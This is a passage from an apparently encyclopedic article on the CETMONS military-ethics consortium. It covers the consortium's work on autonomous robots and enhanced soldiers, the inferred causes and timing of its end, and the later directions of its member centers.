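Marchant and colleagues did not choose among the options and said that countries could combine several. They insisted on acting quickly because, they wrote, people know too little about a technology early on to regulate it well, and later it is too entrenched to change. They believed there was still time to act on robots. Arkin was blunter in Arizona State University's release, warning that people might come to say "we rue the haste" about sending such systems into combat without guidance.

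In the article, the group did not choose between regulating autonomous robots and banning them, but it stated that "autonomous robots will ultimately be deployed" in war. This prediction favors regulation, because anyone who accepts it will naturally think more about how to manage the robots than how to prevent them. No source connects the article to a change in any government's policy.

### Enhanced soldiers

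Patrick Lin told Arizona State University in 2011 that he expected the collaboration to produce findings on military enhancement and cyber warfare next. The Greenwall-funded study led to the 2013 report *Enhanced Warfighters*, on the risks, ethics and policy of enhancing soldiers.

Shannon French wrote the report's section on emotions and honor. The robotics group had considered a robot's lack of fear and anger an advantage, but a treatment that dulled a soldier's emotions might also dull the guilt and sympathy that hold people back from atrocities. In 2014 Lin, Mehlman, Abney, French and five others followed the report with a peer-reviewed book chapter, "Super Soldiers," on the ethical, legal and operational implications.

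## When did CETMONS end, and why?

No known source announces the end of CETMONS or gives a date or reason for it. The consortium probably stopped meeting after September 2014 and had lapsed by the end of 2017. Both dates are inferred from minor evidence, such as the tense of a verb in a journal's introduction and a line in a CV.

### The last signs of activity

The last consortium event on record is the membership meeting of September 6, 2014, the morning after the Cleveland conference. CETMONS scheduled four hours for it, so it may not have expected to close soon. Shannon French gives both days as the dates of the event she co-hosted, so the meeting very likely took place, but what the members decided is unknown. A copy of the consortium's website from September 11, held in a web archive at the University of North Texas, still showed the schedule and gave no date for another meeting. The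 site may have stayed online for years after that.

In their 2015 introduction to the conference papers, Mehlman and Vallejo wrote that the organizer was CETMONS, "which I [Mehlman] then directed." The next sentence describes the consortium in the present tense, as "an affiliation of military, government, and civilian officials and scholars." This wording suggests that Mehlman had left the post within about a year of the conference but thought CETMONS still existed. He did not name a new director, and neither does any other source.

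The date 2017 comes only from French's CV. She writes "present" beside positions she still holds, such as her journal editorships, so the end date looks deliberate. However, the date directly follows a list of her research groups and may apply only to them. She could also have left before the consortium ended, or still counted herself a member after it stopped meeting.

French's list of talks is better evidence. It includes no CETMONS meeting after September 2014, although it has dozens of later events, up to November 2020. She sat on the executive committee, so she would probably have attended at least one later meeting if there had been any.

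She may have chosen 2017 because the grant for the cyberwarfare project that named CETMONS as a partner ran until that September, although no source connects the two. French was still chairing a panel on cyber norms in January 2017. If this project was the consortium's last commitment, 2017 would be a sensible year to count as the end, even with no meetings since 2014.

Tufts University was already calling Allenby the "founding chair" two years before the Cleveland conference, so later pages that use this title do not help to date the end of CETMONS.

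In November 2022, the engineering magazine Civil Engineering (2022) introduced an interview with Allenby by calling him the founding chair of the consortium "at ASU." A summary of the interview, ASU Fulton Schools of Engineering's *What you need to know about this age of civilizational conflict* (2022), changed this to "his leading role in the Consortium." The new wording is almost certainly a loose paraphrase of the magazine, though it suggests that Allenby still held the job and that the consortium was still active. In the interview, Allenby spoke about cyberattacks on water plants, buildings and other infrastructure, and he mentioned no work by the consortium.

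A December 2017 profile in ASU News, however, suggests that CETMONS may no longer have been active. *Looking at war, technology and identity from a moral perspective* covered Allenby's work on the social effects of military technology, including two books and two current initiatives, but didn't mention CETMONS. The omission is weak evidence, but the profile would have been an obvious place to mention a consortium he had founded if it were still active.

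### The move to Cleveland

The directorship moved to Cleveland between the summer of 2012, when Charli Carpenter wrote that ASU's Lincoln Center headed CETMONS, and September 2014. Allenby was "chair" and Mehlman was "director," though, so these could have been separate posts, and Allenby might have kept his.

No source explains the choice of Mehlman, but he was an obvious candidate. He already led a thrust group, and his study of the military's use of genetics ran from 2012 to 2014. It is only a guess, but the timing may be related to Peter French's departure from the Lincoln Center, which Arizona State University dates to 2013. If French had been keeping the consortium going in Tempe, someone elsewhere would have had to take over.

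It is also unclear whether management of the consortium moved with the directorship. Case Western Reserve hosted the 2014 conference, but no source states that the Lincoln Center stopped managing the consortium.

The conference depended heavily on the law school in Cleveland, whose Frederick K. Cox International Law Center hosted it as that year's annual symposium. Mehlman and Vallejo thanked the Wolf Family Foundation for "annual support" that helped the school host such symposia and publish the papers. The foundation was therefore funding a regular event at the law school, and CETMONS organized the program for one year of it. To hold another conference, the consortium would have needed either a second turn at the symposium or a new sponsor.

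### Possible causes

CETMONS faded while its subject was growing, so the cause was probably how the consortium worked rather than waning interest. French kept speaking on the subject, with talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 and on the ethics of high-tech soldiers in 2019, and she addressed the Army War College on emerging technology in June 2019. Armed forces were not giving up robots or cyber weapons.

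CETMONS relied on grants for particular projects. The known grants funded the Greenwall study, which ended in 2013, and the cyberwarfare project, which ended in 2017. Both projects had given some members a reason to work together. The consortium had no known budget of its own, so it probably had no employee whose job was to arrange the next meeting or find the next grant.

But the consortium had apparently managed on very little money for five years, and its members could evidently still get funding for this kind of research without it. French, for example, worked with the Peace Research Institute Oslo on a military artificial intelligence project that had a grant for 2020 to 2022. A shortage of grants explains why the consortium was fragile better than why it ended when it did.

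CETMONS may have ended because its director, Maxwell Mehlman, left. The timing fits, since the last recorded meeting took place under him and he had left the post by the time the papers came out. A small organization can easily stop when its director leaves and nobody takes over. But Mehlman may instead have stepped down because the consortium had no further plans. He stayed involved in military ethics, and in 2022 he became the bioethics reviewer for a Defense Department program on brain injuries and psychological health, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Professor Maxwell Mehlman Appointed Bioethics Reviewer for Department of Defense Research Program* (2022).

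**New leaders at the Lincoln Center.** Peter French had a background in military ethics. By July 2016 the center's director was Jason Robert, who was also a professor in the life sciences. "I'm a philosopher who wants to talk to scientists," he said in The Chautauquan Daily's *Jason Robert to Discuss Collaborative Approach to Ethical Leadership* (2016). There is no evidence that Robert cut the consortium's support, though a director with those interests might well have had less time for it. The center was still running its summer lectures at Chautauqua, where it had held its 2012 council on the laws of war, and Allenby was still one of its professors.

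The center changed much more in 2020, when it moved into ASU's humanities division under Elizabeth Langland, a scholar of Victorian literature. ASU News' *Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics moves to the humanities, appoints new director* reported that the center would focus on ethical innovation and humane technologies. The move came too late to explain why the consortium stopped meeting after 2014.

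Several members took up similar work elsewhere. Allenby's 2016 book on future conflict came out through a different ASU consortium, the Consortium for Science, Policy, and Outcomes. By December 2017 he was co-chairing two initiatives tied to the Center on the Future of War, a joint venture between ASU and the Washington think tank New America.

One of them, the Weaponized Narrative Initiative, dealt with the use of social media to spread targeted propaganda and deepen divisions within a country. Allenby told ASU News that people's identities had "become a battlespace." The other dealt with moral injury, the lasting distress of troops whose sense of honor suffers from what happens in war. It included researchers from King's College in England and the University of New South Wales in Australia, and held a conference in Washington in November 2017.

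These subjects are close to the consortium's. CETMONS had a group on future veterans, and Allenby had always worried about how military technologies affect civilians once they reach them. Weaponized narrative targets civilians from the start. The new initiatives could therefore have taken the time he once gave to CETMONS, and they had the backing of a think tank and a university center.

In 2016 Shannon French became a founding member of the Compass Group, an international research group on military ethics based at the University of New South Wales. She describes its purpose as building up the academic study of applied military ethics and doing joint research useful to the military profession. That is broader than CETMONS's focus on new technology, but it leaves out the consortium's concern with civilian uses. She also dates her work with CETMONS to 2017, a year after she joined the Compass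 Group, so she did not simply leave one for the other.

No source calls any of these organizations a successor to CETMONS. They gave its members other places to work together, but members may have joined them because CETMONS had already become inactive.

CETMONS most likely ended because it depended on a few busy people and had nothing permanent to keep it going without them. Peter French left the Lincoln Center in 2013, Mehlman gave up the directorship soon after the conference, and Allenby found a better-supported base for the same interests. A consortium can end this way without anyone deciding to close it, which would also explain why nobody announced its end.

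### The member centers today

Military technology no longer appears among the Lincoln Center's main subjects. Gaymon Bennett succeeded Langland as director (ASU News, 2023), and Joan McGregor, who works on bioethics, environmental ethics and justice in food systems, took over on August 15, 2024. ASU News' *ASU Professor Joan McGregor named new director of Lincoln Center* (2024) described the center's mission as exploring responsible uses of AI and developing more humane technologies. In 2026 the research menu on the center's *Affiliated Faculty* page listed projects on civic virtues, research integrity and a responsible AI curriculum, but none on the military. That spring the center was also offering ASU faculty seed grants for work in applied ethics generally, so a military project could still get a little funding there.

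Other parts of ASU have continued to work on the ethics of military technology. The university's list of defense experts includes Nancy Cooke, a psychologist at its Center for Human, AI and Robot Teaming, which studies the legal and ethical issues that may arise as robots gain autonomy. In April 2026 ASU held a webinar on the ethics of military brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect a person's brain directly to a machine. INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, announced the webinar in its *Publications* but did not say which part of ASU organized it. ASU had used a similar technology, helmets for silent communication, to introduce CETMONS in 2009.

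Ronald Arkin directed Georgia Tech's Mobile Robot Laboratory until 2022 and is now an emeritus professor there, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Ronald Arkin*. It is unknown whether anyone has continued the lab's work on ethical weapons. Cal Poly's Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group still counts security and defense among its main areas. The Stockdale Center remains part of the Naval Academy, where military ethics is a permanent subject, but its current work on new weapons is harder to document. The most recent example on record is French's March 2019 talk on targeting and bioenhancement at the academy's annual McCain Conference.

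The Inamori Center has the clearest continuing link, though its director has just changed. French directed it until December 2025, and Case Western Reserve University confirmed Eileen Anderson as her successor in January 2026. The university's *Eileen Anderson named director* still described military ethics as a strength, with faculty studying how to prevent war crimes and how dehumanization affects conflicts, and credited the center with grant-funded research on the ethics of emerging technologies. French continues to direct the university's master's program in military ethics. Anderson, an anthropologist who studies young people's mental health, plans to consult colleagues across the university before she settles the center's priorities.
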